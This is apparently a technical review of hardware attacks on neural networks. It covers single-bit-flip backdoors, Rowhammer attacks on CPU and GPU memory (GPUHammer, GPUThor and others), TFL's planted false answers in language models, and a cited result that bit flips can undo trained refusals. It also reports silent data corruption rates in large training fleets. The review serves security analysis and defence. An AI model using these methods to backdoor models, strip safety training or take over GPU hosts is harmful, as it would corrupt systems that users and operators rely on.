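| With trigger | 10 | 14 | 10.5 | 18 |

The flip alone changes a score by less than a tenth, and the network still outputs "stop". With the trigger alone, "stop" still scores 14 and the speed limit 10.5. The speed limit scores higher only when the flip and the trigger are both present.

Li and colleagues tested single-bit-flip attacks on four networks, including a vision transformer, which has the same basic design as a language model.

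| Network and data | Accuracy before | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success | Trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.3% |
| VGG-16, German road signs | 90.9% | 0.16 | 99.4% | 4.6% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 0.05 | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.003 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The last column shows that the trigger does almost nothing by itself, which makes this the clearest evidence that a flip can create a backdoor. The rates are nearly perfect partly because the researchers kept only pairs of weight and trigger that had already worked on a sample of 1,024 images. This is fair because an attacker would do the same, and there are many weights to choose from. In the last layer of the first network, 789 of 5,120 weights had a suitable bit pattern, as did 57,574 of 768,000 in the vision transformer.

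Further training does not reliably remove the problem. After five more rounds of training, the average success of the old triggers fell to 13% or less. But when Li and colleagues also tried neighbouring bits of the same weights, the best pair for each network still reached about 99%.

The study provides less evidence from physical hardware. Li and colleagues mapped 22,918 weak cells on two desktop computers, one with DDR3 and one with DDR4, and report that they could flip chosen bits there. They do not report accuracy or attack success separately for a network altered this way. The figures in the table are best read as the effect of the one intended flip alone. A companion study, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025), extends the claim to compressed models, reporting an average attack success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy.

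### Flips that nobody planned

Rowhammer acts on a whole row of memory, so every weak cell in the row may flip along with the one the attacker wants. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROBBIN* that this undermines any backdoor designed without regard to the particular memory chip. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020), an attack meant only to ruin accuracy, showed an early sign of the problem when extra flips unexpectedly weakened it.

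ROBBIN reverses the order of the design. The researchers first measured which bits flip on a given memory module, then searched for a way to place the model's pages so that all the resulting flips, intended or not, together create a backdoor. They tested each candidate placement by running the network with its full set of flips and measuring accuracy and attack success. A version of the search that ignored stray flips could not exceed 50% attack success without losing accuracy.

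The researchers carried out the attack on three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The networks were ResNet-20 and VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10 and stored with either 8-bit or 32-bit weights. The attack success rate was about 90% in every combination, with clean accuracy above 83%. The 8-bit ResNet-20 took 70 to 86 flips, including stray flips, and the 8-bit VGG-16 took 201 to 434.

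Roy and colleagues also ran the one-flip attack on the same modules. The undamaged 32-bit networks scored 90.2% (ResNet-20) and 93.3% (VGG-16).

| Module | Pages with weak cells | One-flip attack on ResNet-20: clean accuracy, attack success | One-flip attack on VGG-16: clean accuracy, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | worked well | 75.2%, 77.3% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 77.7%, 83.2% | 52.5%, 85.6% |
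| Samsung | 60.9% | 64.2%, 66.7% | 66.7%, 70.1% |

A loss of 13 to 41 points is far larger than the hundredths of a point that Li and colleagues report. The larger loss is plausible for 32-bit weights, because at the rate that Hong and colleagues estimated for VGG16, twenty random flips would do serious harm nearly one time in four.

Still, the comparison may impose harsher conditions than a real attacker would face. Roy and colleagues fixed the trigger's size and position for all methods, but the one-flip attack depends on shaping the trigger freely. They also hammered each page long enough to produce all its reproducible flips. An attacker with hundreds of suitable weights could look for a placement with few unintended flips, and the good result on the SK Hynix module shows that such placements exist.

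A 4-kilobyte page holds 1,024 32-bit weights in any model, so the paper can't be right that VGG-16 had heavier losses because a page holds more weights when the model is larger. The Samsung module has more weak pages than the Micron one but reduced VGG-16's accuracy less, so which bits flip seems to matter more than how many.

The two studies are therefore compatible. One flip is enough to give a network a backdoor, but in real memory, other bits often flip with it, and the outcome then varies from chip to chip. Roy and colleagues show that an attacker who has measured the chip can work around these extra flips.

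With 8-bit weights, the re-run of the method by Tol and colleagues had mixed results. In VGG-16, up to 3,409 flips left accuracy at about 92%, which supports the claim that stray flips do little harm to the network, but they did harm the backdoor, which worked only 63% of the time. In the much smaller ResNet-20, 100 to 115 flips lowered accuracy from 90.7% to an average of 80.4%.

One weakness of ROBBIN is that its trigger often works without any bit flips, as the test of a countermeasure showed. The trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels on a 32-by-32 image, about a tenth of its area. With no flips, it fools the 32-bit ResNet-20 in 49% of cases and the 8-bit version in 62%. The flips raised these rates to 90% and 95% on the Micron module, so they account for less than half of each figure. The backdoored ResNet-20 also loses about five points of clean accuracy. A user might not notice the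 loss, but repeating the original test on the running copy would reveal it.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026), by three of the four researchers behind ROBBIN, applies the same design to a model that runs on a graphics processor. The experiments used an Intel desktop chip whose built-in graphics unit shares main memory with the processor, so a program on the processor could corrupt the weights that the graphics unit reads. Across six combinations of network and number format, with 70 to 1,701 flips, attack success averaged 88.9%, and average clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 86.3%. The attacking program must be able to pause the victim's program, which operating systems normally allow only to the same user or an administrator. The other attacks assume less access. Data-centre GPUs have their own memory, and attacking that memory requires a different method.

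### Wrong answers to chosen questions

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, whose earlier attack ruined language models with a single bit flip, tried in *TFL* (2026) to make models answer particular questions falsely without affecting their other answers. The two questions were who the first president of the United States was and which mountain is the highest in the world. The attack needs no added trigger because the question itself sets off the false answer. The search favours flips that make the false answer more likely and penalises those that make the model worse on unrelated text.

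The table gives the number of flips and the scores afterwards, first for 8-bit weights and then for bfloat16. The three tests cover reading comprehension, school mathematics and trivia.

| Model | Flips | Reading | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 13 / 14 | 56% / 54% | 65% / 75% | 36% / 37% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 4 / 3 | 76% / 71% | 81% / 85% | 48% / 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 14 billion | 7 / 7 | 62% / 67% | 65% / 68% | 52% / 51% |

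All three models gave the false answers. Because success means two wrong answers, there is no attack success rate over many prompts to compare with those of the image classifiers.

It is also hard to say how far the models' scores fell, because Guo and colleagues do not list the undamaged models' scores beside these. After a different attack with 50 flips, listed for comparison, the same models scored 61 to 73% on trivia, so the undamaged models presumably scored at least that much. Unless the two attacks were scored differently, a handful of flips meant to change two facts lowered scores on general factual questions by 15 to 30 points.

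The number of flips needed depends on how far-fetched the false answer is. It took one flip to make Qwen3 name William Henry Harrison, a real president, and eight to make it name "Sakiko". Before the attack, the model gave the words of the first answer a typical probability of about 1 in 1,800, and those of the second about 1 in 5 million. Getting an unrelated name and an invented mountain together took 32 flips, and the trivia score fell to 32%.

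Guo and colleagues describe a Rowhammer setup and report finding about 5.5 million weak cells, but they give no separate results for a model altered on that hardware, so their evidence for the attack is in effect simulated. The main test machine had 8 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with 8 billion weights in bfloat16, which needs 16 gigabytes.

Chosen bit flips may also target safety training. Guo and colleagues cite *PrisonBreak* (2024), in which Coalson and colleagues report that fewer than 25 flips can undo a language model's trained refusals.

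### What nobody has tried

None of these studies shows a backdoor planted by physical bit flips in a working language model. The largest network with a measured physical backdoor is Wang and colleagues' 32-bit ResNet-50, at about 97 megabytes. An 8-billion-weight language model in bfloat16 is more than 160 times as large. Roy and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

A larger model could be easier or harder to attack. It fills more pages, so more of its useful weights will line up with weak cells. But the search becomes slower, because testing each candidate flip requires running the whole model. Guo and colleagues needed seven to eight minutes to choose each flip on two data-centre GPUs, and they did not have to restrict the choice to bits that a given memory chip can flip.

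The physical experiments also ran on desktop computers whose processors do not support ECC. SECDED, if switched on, would undo the one-flip backdoor by correcting its single flip. All the attacks require the attacker to know the weights and run a program on the same machine, and the physical ones also require a map of that machine's weak cells. Li and colleagues judge the practical risk to be low because of the first two requirements.

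## Rowhammer experiments on real memory chips

In a physical attack, the attacker has to get the victim's weights onto weak memory cells without being able to read or write the victim's memory. Experiments on real chips show which hardware allows this and how much control it can give the attacker.

### What a physical attack needs

Rowhammer requires neither physical access nor administrator rights, but the attacker's program must run on the victim's machine and use the same memory bank as the victim. To reach a model in a graphics card's memory, the attacker normally has to share the card. Some cloud services allow this by letting several users' programs take turns on one GPU. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) assumed this arrangement in *GPUHammer*, the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. Outsiders cannot get access this way if the operator runs only its own programs on its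 GPUs.

The attacker also needs to know where the weak cells are, which differs from chip to chip, even within one product. In *GDDRHammer* (2026), Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 17 NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation cards. One showed no flips, and the others ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. An attacker therefore has to test the particular card they are targeting, and can do so using memory that belongs to their own program.

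The victim's weights must then lie on suitable weak cells. The attacker can't choose where the system stores them, but the software that assigns memory often works in a predictable order, so a program can influence where other data ends up by requesting memory for itself. To ruin a network with 16-bit floating-point weights, an attacker can use almost any weak cell that coincides with the top exponent bit of a weight, and one in every sixteen bits is a top exponent bit. Inserting a backdoor requires more precise placement, because the flip must occur in one of a few particular bits.

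Finally, the attack must flip a bit before the row is refreshed. Between two refreshes of a row, a memory bank on the A6000 can open its rows about 500,000 times in total, and the most sensitive cells flip after about 12,000 openings of a neighbouring row. However, the attacker must use most of the available openings on decoy rows to keep target row refresh from detecting the real attack. Much of the progress in Rowhammer attacks has come from using the limited number of openings more efficiently.

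The number of row openings needed to flip a bit has also fallen as manufacturers packed cells more densely. Kim and colleagues needed 139,000 in DDR3. Hu and colleagues cite later measurements of about 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type of memory used in phones.

### Attacks on main memory

DeepHammer, which Yao, Rakin and Fan published in 2020, was the first end-to-end attack of this kind on a neural network. It restricted the gradient search from Rakin and Fan's earlier simulations to bits that could be flipped in the memory, then used Rowhammer to flip the bits it selected while the network was running. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The physical backdoors in the previous section also combine a search with a map of weak cells.

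Target row refresh was meant to stop Rowhammer in DDR4, but according to Hu and colleagues, an attack called TRRespass still caused flips in roughly 30% of modern DDR4 modules. A later attack, Blacksmith, caused up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte on DDR4. Lin and colleagues compare graphics memory against this rate, the highest they cite in *GPUThor*. They also cite *FLIPPYRAM* (2026), a large-scale study of how common Rowhammer is, as evidence that attacks on main memory routinely cause far more flips than the early attacks on GPUs did.

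DDR5, the current standard, adds error correction inside each memory chip. Hu and colleagues credit *Phoenix* (2026) with the first successful Rowhammer attack on modern DDR5 while this correction was active. The standard also includes a refresh management command, which gives a chip extra time to refresh threatened rows during heavy use. Memory modules advertise support for this command, but *McSee* (2025) found that no processor issued it.

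Servers usually have a layer of ECC separate from any in the chips, but it doesn't reliably stop Rowhammer either. *ECCploit* (2019) defeated it on DDR3, and *ECC.fail* (2025) did the same on DDR4 servers. Rowhammer attacks on server memory are therefore possible in principle, although the physical backdoors described so far would not work there without changes.

### The first flips in graphics memory

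Most large models run from the memory of a GPU, but until 2025 nobody had used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. Such an attack looked difficult for three reasons. GPU memory takes up to four times as long to respond as main memory, which limits how fast a single thread can open rows. NVIDIA's A6000 card refreshes its rows every 22 milliseconds, which leaves less time for an attack than DDR5 does. NVIDIA also keeps secret how addresses correspond to physical rows, so an attacker has to infer the layout from tiny differences in response time.

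In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues overcame the slow response by running many threads at once, as GPUs are designed to do. The threads opened rows about five times as often as a single thread could. The researchers tested four of the 384 memory banks on one A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 and ECC turned off, and found eight bit flips, with at least one in each bank tested.

Lin and colleagues used the eight bit flips they had found to attack five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. In each attack, they arranged for a single flip to hit the top exponent bit of a weight. They report on the attack's website that accuracy fell by 56 to 80 percentage points, to below 1% in all five classifiers. In one case it fell from 80% to 0.1%.

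So few flips are enough because, as the simulations showed, changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 does serious damage in a large share of a classifier's weights. An attacker who finds one weak cell in the right position within a 16-bit number has millions of weights to choose from. If eight weak cells sit at random positions, the chance that at least one falls on a top exponent bit is about 40%, and each additional weak cell raises that chance.

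The direction of a flip also matters, because flips from 0 to 1 favour the attacker. On one A6000, Hu and colleagues counted 347 flips from 0 to 1 and only 32 from 1 to 0. But in *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues got most of their flips when the victim rows held only ones, which can only turn into zeros. It is therefore unclear whether flips in graphics memory generally go in the damaging direction.

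GPUHammer shows that physical bit flips can ruin a neural network on a graphics card, but it is weak evidence about more precise attacks. With eight flips in half a gigabyte, an attacker who needs to flip one particular bit of one particular weight will almost never find a suitable weak cell.

### From damaged weights to control of the machine

Three papers from April 2026 describe attacks on a different target, the GPU's page tables, which record which part of physical memory each program's addresses refer to. These tables keep programs out of each other's memory, but they are stored in the same GDDR memory as other data. If a bit flip changes an entry, the program that uses it can reach memory that belongs to another program. If the changed entry leads to another page table, the program can rewrite its own permissions and then read or write any memory.

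In *GDDRHammer*, Hu and colleagues used one flip in this way to reach all of the GPU's memory and then all of the computer's main memory. Once they had found a usable flip on the card, this took 63.2 seconds on average over 100 trials. Only 9.2% of the flips they observed were usable, because a flip must hit the right part of an entry and lie far enough from the attacker's own data. At that rate, the eight flips of the first GPU attack would have included less than one usable flip on average, so the researchers first had to find a way to cause many more.

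The newer method worked partly by disturbing a row from both sides and partly by attacking several banks at once. On the same card and four banks, it produced 379 flips, compared with 11 for the earlier method. The researchers then ran it on all 17 A6000 cards for six hours each and found flips on 16, with an average of 1,032 per gigabyte.

That average is uncertain because it is extrapolated from a small part of each card's memory. The researchers divided the number of flips by the amount of memory they had attacked in six hours. Their hourly rates imply that each card's figure comes from between 7 and 123 flips in roughly 30 megabytes. The finding that nearly every A6000 is vulnerable does not depend on this extrapolation.

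Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, attacked the page directory, which sits one level above the page tables, and also reached the main memory. On the RTX 3060, a cheaper and very common desktop card, they found over 1,100 flips (1,171 according to Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs*, 2026). On an A6000, GeForge found only 18 flips per gigabyte, hardly more than GPUHammer. The high count on the RTX 3060 may therefore be due more to that card, or to how much of its memory the researchers tested, than to a stronger attack.

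Both attacks reach main memory only if the computer's IOMMU is off. This unit limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can access. It is off by default, according to press coverage quoted in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. The attack in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) works even with the IOMMU on. It first takes over the GPU's memory and then exploits bugs in NVIDIA's driver, the software through which the operating system controls the card. According to the summary in Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption* (2026), this gives the attacker a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights. NVIDIA could fix those bugs in software, but this would not stop the bit flips or protect the data in the GPU's own memory.

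With these attacks, flipping one bit in a page table lets an attacker write any values to any part of GPU memory, including the weights of other users' models. The attacker no longer has to find a weak cell for every change, as they would when flipping bits in the weights directly. Keeping the weights secret no longer protects a company either, because an attacker who controls the GPU can copy them and then work out which ones to change.

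An attacker with that much control would often find it easier to alter the program that runs the model, or to replace its answers, than to make small changes to the weights. Changing the weights would mainly appeal to an attacker who wants to avoid detection by someone who checks the software but not the weights in memory.

### Causing enough flips to defeat ECC

Switching on ECC stopped all four of these GPU attacks because its SECDED code corrects any isolated bit flip. GPUThor is the first GPU attack to bypass ECC. The Toronto group behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach is due to present it in November 2026.

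Earlier attacks on GPUs opened each decoy row about as often as each row that disturbs the victim. There were far more decoys, so they took up most of the openings. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues shifted more of the openings to the disturbing rows without target row refresh detecting them, and opened these rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had. The table gives their comparison of flips per gigabyte, all with ECC off. The figures for earlier attacks come from the papers that reported those attacks.

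| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The highest figure is about two thirds of Blacksmith's maximum on DDR4. The paper's headline claim of up to 23,500 times as many flips compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000, and the A5000 is a more vulnerable card. When the researchers ran both attacks on the same card, GPUThor caused 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. The researchers also extrapolated the per-gigabyte figures from four banks, about 1% of each card's memory, although this time the banks contained tens of thousands of flips.

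GPUThor produces so many flips that finding a usable one takes almost no time. On the A6000, taking over the machine took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method, nearly all of it spent looking for a flip in the right place, compared with 1.1 minutes with GPUThor.

The large number of flips also defeats ECC. These cards protect memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and SECDED fails to correct a block only if at least two of its bits flip. The four banks tested on the A6000 contain about 34 million blocks, so if flips are scattered at random, each pair of flips has a 1 in 34 million chance of sharing a block. Eight flips form 28 pairs, which makes the chance of a double flip less than one in a million. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of flips. GPUThor's 57,247 flips on the A6000 form 1.6 billion pairs, so about 49 pairs should share a block.

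The next table applies this estimate to all four cards and compares it with the double flips that the researchers found with ECC off.

| Card | Flips in four banks | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 |

The 387 double flips are only slightly more than chance would produce, so the attack needs no special technique for placing two flips side by side. The researchers also found two triple flips, both on the A5000, where chance would produce about one triple flip in every two such tests. For GDDRHammer's 379 flips on the A6000, the same estimate puts the chance of even one double flip at about 1 in 470, which is why ECC still seemed a sound defence in April 2026.

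Lin and colleagues then repeated the attack with ECC switched on, but only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that doesn't let customers enable ECC. In four banks, they caused 94 detected uncorrectable errors and one silent error, more than the 53 double flips found on this card with ECC off. The detected errors occurred about once an hour. For the A5000, the researchers estimate one every 20 minutes.

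Recovering from each detected error can take about 20 minutes in a data centre, so at one error an hour, a server would be unavailable 22.7% of the time. The card also retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. After 18 hours of attack, the A6000 had used up all eight spares in one bank and reported itself as defective.

The silent error was a triple flip, which the card miscorrected by changing a fourth bit, as in the textbook example of SECDED. The researchers used this error to gain administrator rights on the computer, even with the IOMMU on. They also gained these rights with double flips when the IOMMU was off. The card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs after it detects an uncorrectable error, and during that time the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table to change main memory. Of the 94 detected errors,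 26 were in a suitable position.

ECC still makes the attack much harder. On the A6000, preparation took about four days with ECC on and about a minute with it off. The researchers had the card to themselves in this test, so they took over the host computer rather than attacking another user's model on the same GPU. From there, an attacker could reach other programs on the machine.

These errors would be much less useful for attacking the weights directly. After a double flip, the card shuts down the model within milliseconds, so users lose the service but receive few, if any, wrong answers. A triple flip leaves four wrong bits in a block of eight 16-bit weights, and which four depends on the chip. This could ruin a model if one of them is a top exponent bit, but it is nearly useless for a backdoor, which requires changing particular bits. With ECC on, an attacker who wants to make a chosen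 change to a model would realistically have to take control of the machine first.

### What more flips mean for chosen bits

Without ECC, GPUThor's flip rates are high enough that some of the simulated attacks on language models could be carried out on real hardware. One such attack flips the 40 critical bits that Guo and colleagues found in the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights.

GPUs assign memory in units of 2 megabytes by default, so an A6000 has 24,576 places to put the unit that contains a given bit. At 16 flips per gigabyte, one memory cell in 537 million is weak, and the chance that at least one of these placements puts the bit on a weak cell is about 1 in 22,000. At 114,488 flips per gigabyte, one cell in 75,000 is weak, and the chance rises to more than one in four. Across all 40 bits, about 13 such placements should exist, or six or seven if half the weak cells flip in the wrong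 direction.

This rough estimate assumes that the attacker can get any unit of the model stored anywhere on the card, although the model would fill more than half of the memory. *GPUHammer* physically tested only image classifiers. But the calculation suggests that on a card with ECC off, the scarcity of weak cells no longer rules out single-flip attacks on language models. Attacks that need a dozen or more particular flips remain much harder, because each flip needs its own matching weak cell.

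### NVIDIA's advice

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer with a security notice in July 2025 that recommends enabling ECC. On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and, according to Lin and colleagues, slows inference by up to 10%. Hu and colleagues note that workstation cards with GDDR6 come with ECC off because of this overhead. A customer who rents a card may not be able to turn it on.

NVIDIA gave the same advice after GDDRHammer. It received a report from the GPUBreach researchers on 11 November 2025 and replied that it might update its notice, according to CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption*. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA that GPUThor defeats ECC. The company asked them to keep the results secret until 25 August 2026, when it planned to release a new security notice.

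The researchers call the advice to enable ECC insufficient and want stronger error correction and better countermeasures in the memory itself, but their results support following the advice. ECC corrects nearly all of the flips and turns most of the rest into crashes, which an operator will notice. GPUThor can cause tens of thousands of flips in four banks of an A6000, and one combination of them went undetected with ECC enabled.

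### Cards that showed no flips

The table combines the results of the GPU studies, sorted by memory type. Ampere is the generation of NVIDIA chips introduced in 2020, and Ada is its successor.

| Memory | Cards with flips | Cards without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, 16 of 17 A6000 in the largest test | A10, RTX 3080 Mobile, 1 of 17 A6000 |
| GDDR6, Ada | none | RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada, L4, L40 |
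| GDDR6X | none | RTX 4090 |
| HBM | none | A30, A100 |

*GPUThor* states in its discussion that the attack works on all the Ampere cards with GDDR6 tested, but its appendix lists two such cards, the A10 and the RTX 3080 Mobile, among those without flips. Vulnerability therefore varies even among cards of the same generation and memory type. The A10 is a data-centre card with the same processor design as the A6000, so the difference between them probably lies in the memory chips or their built-in countermeasures.

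Ada cards resisted Rowhammer in two independent studies. Hu and colleagues tested eight and found no flips. They describe the cards' memory as GDDR6X and suggest that it may have different countermeasures. Lin and colleagues, however, list the Ada workstation cards under GDDR6. If that is right, a change of memory type can't explain why those cards resist.

Finding no flips on a card is weak evidence that it is safe, because an attack tuned to one chip's countermeasures often fails on another until someone adapts it. On the A6000, the best published rate rose from 16 flips per gigabyte to over 100,000 within about a year, with no change to the hardware. GPUThor tested only one gigabyte on each of the resistant cards, using an attack developed on vulnerable cards.

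This caution applies especially to HBM, the memory in the data-centre GPUs that run most of the largest models. Nobody has reported flips on a GPU with HBM. But *GPUHammer* notes that other researchers attached HBM2 chips to a laboratory test board and could flip bits after about 20,000 openings of a row. The cells are therefore vulnerable, and the protection must come from the countermeasures around them or from the difficulty of opening rows fast enough through a GPU.

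For the H100, which uses the newer HBM3, Lin and colleagues give an argument but no experimental results. HBM3 corrects errors inside the chip, as does the GDDR7 memory of the RTX 5090 gaming card, and this probably hides single flips. The researchers add that an attack that flips several bits at once might get past the correction. Phoenix has since done so on DDR5, which also corrects errors inside the chip.

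Small samples limit all of these results. Manufacturers solder graphics memory to the card, so researchers can't swap modules as they do with main memory, and each additional test can require a card worth thousands of dollars. GPUThor's results come from one card of each model, and those with ECC on come from a single A6000. All 25 cards in the largest study had memory made by Samsung, so its results may not hold for cards with memory from other manufacturers.

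All of these flips occurred on machines that the researchers owned or rented in the cloud. There is no publicly known case of a Rowhammer attack on a neural network in actual use. Such an attack could be hard to recognise because it leaves the model's file unchanged. A sudden rise in corrected errors could reveal the attack, but the card counts these errors only when ECC is on.

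## Silent data corruption recorded in large fleets

Companies that run hundreds of thousands of machines keep finding chips that compute wrong results without being attacked. The first detailed reports, in 2021, covered ordinary processors (CPUs). Since 2023, operators have also published figures for the GPUs and other accelerators that train language models.

### Processors that miscalculate

A processor contains several cores, each of which can run its own program. *Cores that don't count*, by Govindaraju and other Google engineers, describes cores that sometimes gave wrong answers although they had passed the manufacturer's tests. Google learned of them from its software teams. In one case, a large data-analysis program gave wrong answers because a few processors mishandled some rarely used instructions. Google reported a few bad cores per several thousand machines but did not publish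 an exact rate.

Facebook, now Meta, traced its best-known case of silent data corruption after database files went missing, as Dixit and colleagues described. The company also ran a large library of tests across its data centres and found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. This fits the rate of about one per thousand that Meta later reported.

Meta (2022) compares two ways of looking for these faults. Engineers can take a machine out of service and test it thoroughly, or run short checks while it does its normal work. According to the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, the short checks detect 70% of the corruptions in Meta's fleet within 15 days. Only the thorough tests find the rest, and each machine gets those about once every six months, so a defective processor can stay in service for months.

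Alibaba published a more precise rate of 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, or about one in 2,800. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months. They used 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer, which also confirmed every faulty processor they counted.

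| When Alibaba tested | Faulty processors found per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| On delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| On arrival at the data centre | 0.180 |
| After reinstalling the system, just before use | 2.306 |
| During regular tests in service | 0.348 |

Almost two thirds of the faulty processors failed at the third stage, after passing both earlier ones. About a tenth failed only after entering service, and some of those had already passed several rounds of regular tests. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a processor is sound.

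The rate also differed by a factor of more than 100 between chip designs, from 0.08 to 9.3 per 10,000, and was no lower in newer designs. A company's average therefore depends heavily on which chips it bought, and also on the tests it used. In about half of Alibaba's faulty processors, every core was defective, which Google had considered rare. Wang and colleagues think their tests are better at finding faults in the way cores share data.

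Even Alibaba's figure is probably too low, because the researchers found some faults that the test programs could not detect, and faulty processors still disrupted the company's services. In floating-point calculations, the defective processors mostly flipped bits in the mantissa, so many of the results were only slightly wrong. People are unlikely to notice such small errors unless they check the arithmetic itself.

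### Corruption that interrupts training

Training a large language model runs a single job on far more chips at once. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models on a big fleet of TPUs, its own AI chips, spread over several data centres. In the models' technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google wrote that it expected silent data corruption to affect training "every week or two".

Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on supercomputing, points out that Google did not say exactly how it detected these events. It is therefore unclear whether the estimate covers all corruption or only errors large enough to stand out. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the procedure in more detail for a later generation of models. When a training step produces suspicious measurements, the system immediately repeats the step and compares checksums from each chip to find where the data went wrong.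 An error that leaves the measurements looking normal would not trigger this search.

Meta's figures for Llama 3 are more useful because they can be used to calculate a rate per GPU. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, 47 planned and 419 unexpected. Lockwood lists six of these interruptions as silent data corruption, and Tung and colleagues give the share as 1.4%, which matches six out of 419.

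The run used 16,384 H100 GPUs, so the calculation is

16,384 GPUs × 54 days = 884,736 GPU-days

884,736 GPU-days ÷ 6 cases ≈ 147,000 GPU-days per case.

At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a case about every day and a half. The Llama 3 run had one every nine days, close to the one every week or two that Google expected for Gemini. But Google's estimate can't be converted into a rate per chip without the number of TPUs. At Meta's rate, a fleet of roughly 10,500 to 21,000 chips would have one event every week or two, so if Google used more chips than that, its rate per chip was lower.

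Six cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the cases were independent, a true average of anywhere from two to 13 per run could plausibly have produced six. The average time between cases on 100,000 GPUs would then be between 16 hours and four days. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, because one defective GPU can cause several cases.

More importantly, the six cases include only errors that someone noticed. Meta counted interruptions, so its list would omit a wrong result that didn't stop training. The easiest errors to notice are infinity and "not a number". When Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a GPU, these two made up only 1% of about 600 million corrupted values. Half were zeros, and nearly all the rest were ordinary-looking numbers. A defect usually corrupts many values at once, so the share of incidents that produce an infinity or "not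 a number" is probably higher than 1%, but an operator who checked only for these could still miss many incidents.

The count could also be slightly too high. Meta classed silent data corruption among suspected rather than confirmed hardware problems, so one of the six cases may have had another cause.

Later papers have also misreported the Llama 3 figures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives the time between hardware failures as 2.78 hours, and other work has repeated this. But 2.78 hours is the average time between all 466 interruptions over the 54 days, including planned maintenance. Unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours on average. Meta attributed about 78% of these to hardware, or roughly one hardware failure every four hours.

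### Newer counts from Meta and ByteDance

Two reports from 2026 cover more computing time than the Llama 3 run. One of them, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), describes a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Its table lists a total of 678 unexpected interruptions, with 37 (5.5%) classed as numerical errors and silent data corruption. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

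In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. All of them belonged to a single expert in one layer. GPUs commonly process numbers in groups of 32, so a fault that hit one such group could produce this pattern. The engineers used the position of the weights to identify the server that stored them.

Salpekar and colleagues report an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, but not the total computing time behind the table. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual for the H100, the 678 interruptions correspond to about 2.4 million GPU-days. The rate of numerical interruptions would then be one per 64,000 GPU-days, more than twice the Llama 3 rate, though this category is broader because it also includes "not a number" errors.

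*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program used at ByteDance to check parts of the arithmetic during training. In 35 million GPU-hours, it confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Most had not triggered the usual alarms for infinite or "not a number" values. Other methods, such as periodically repeating a task, found only one further case.

| Training jobs | Cases | Faulty hardware | GPU-days per case | Interval on 100,000 GPUs |
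|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 | not given | 147,000 | 35 hours |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 37 | 7 servers | about 64,000 | about 15 hours |
| ByteDance | 18 | 13 GPUs | 81,000 | 19 hours |

ByteDance's rate is nearly twice that of Llama 3. ByteDance looked for wrong arithmetic directly instead of waiting for symptoms, which would be expected to find more cases, but with so few cases the difference could also be chance. The companies also ran different software and had screened their GPUs differently.

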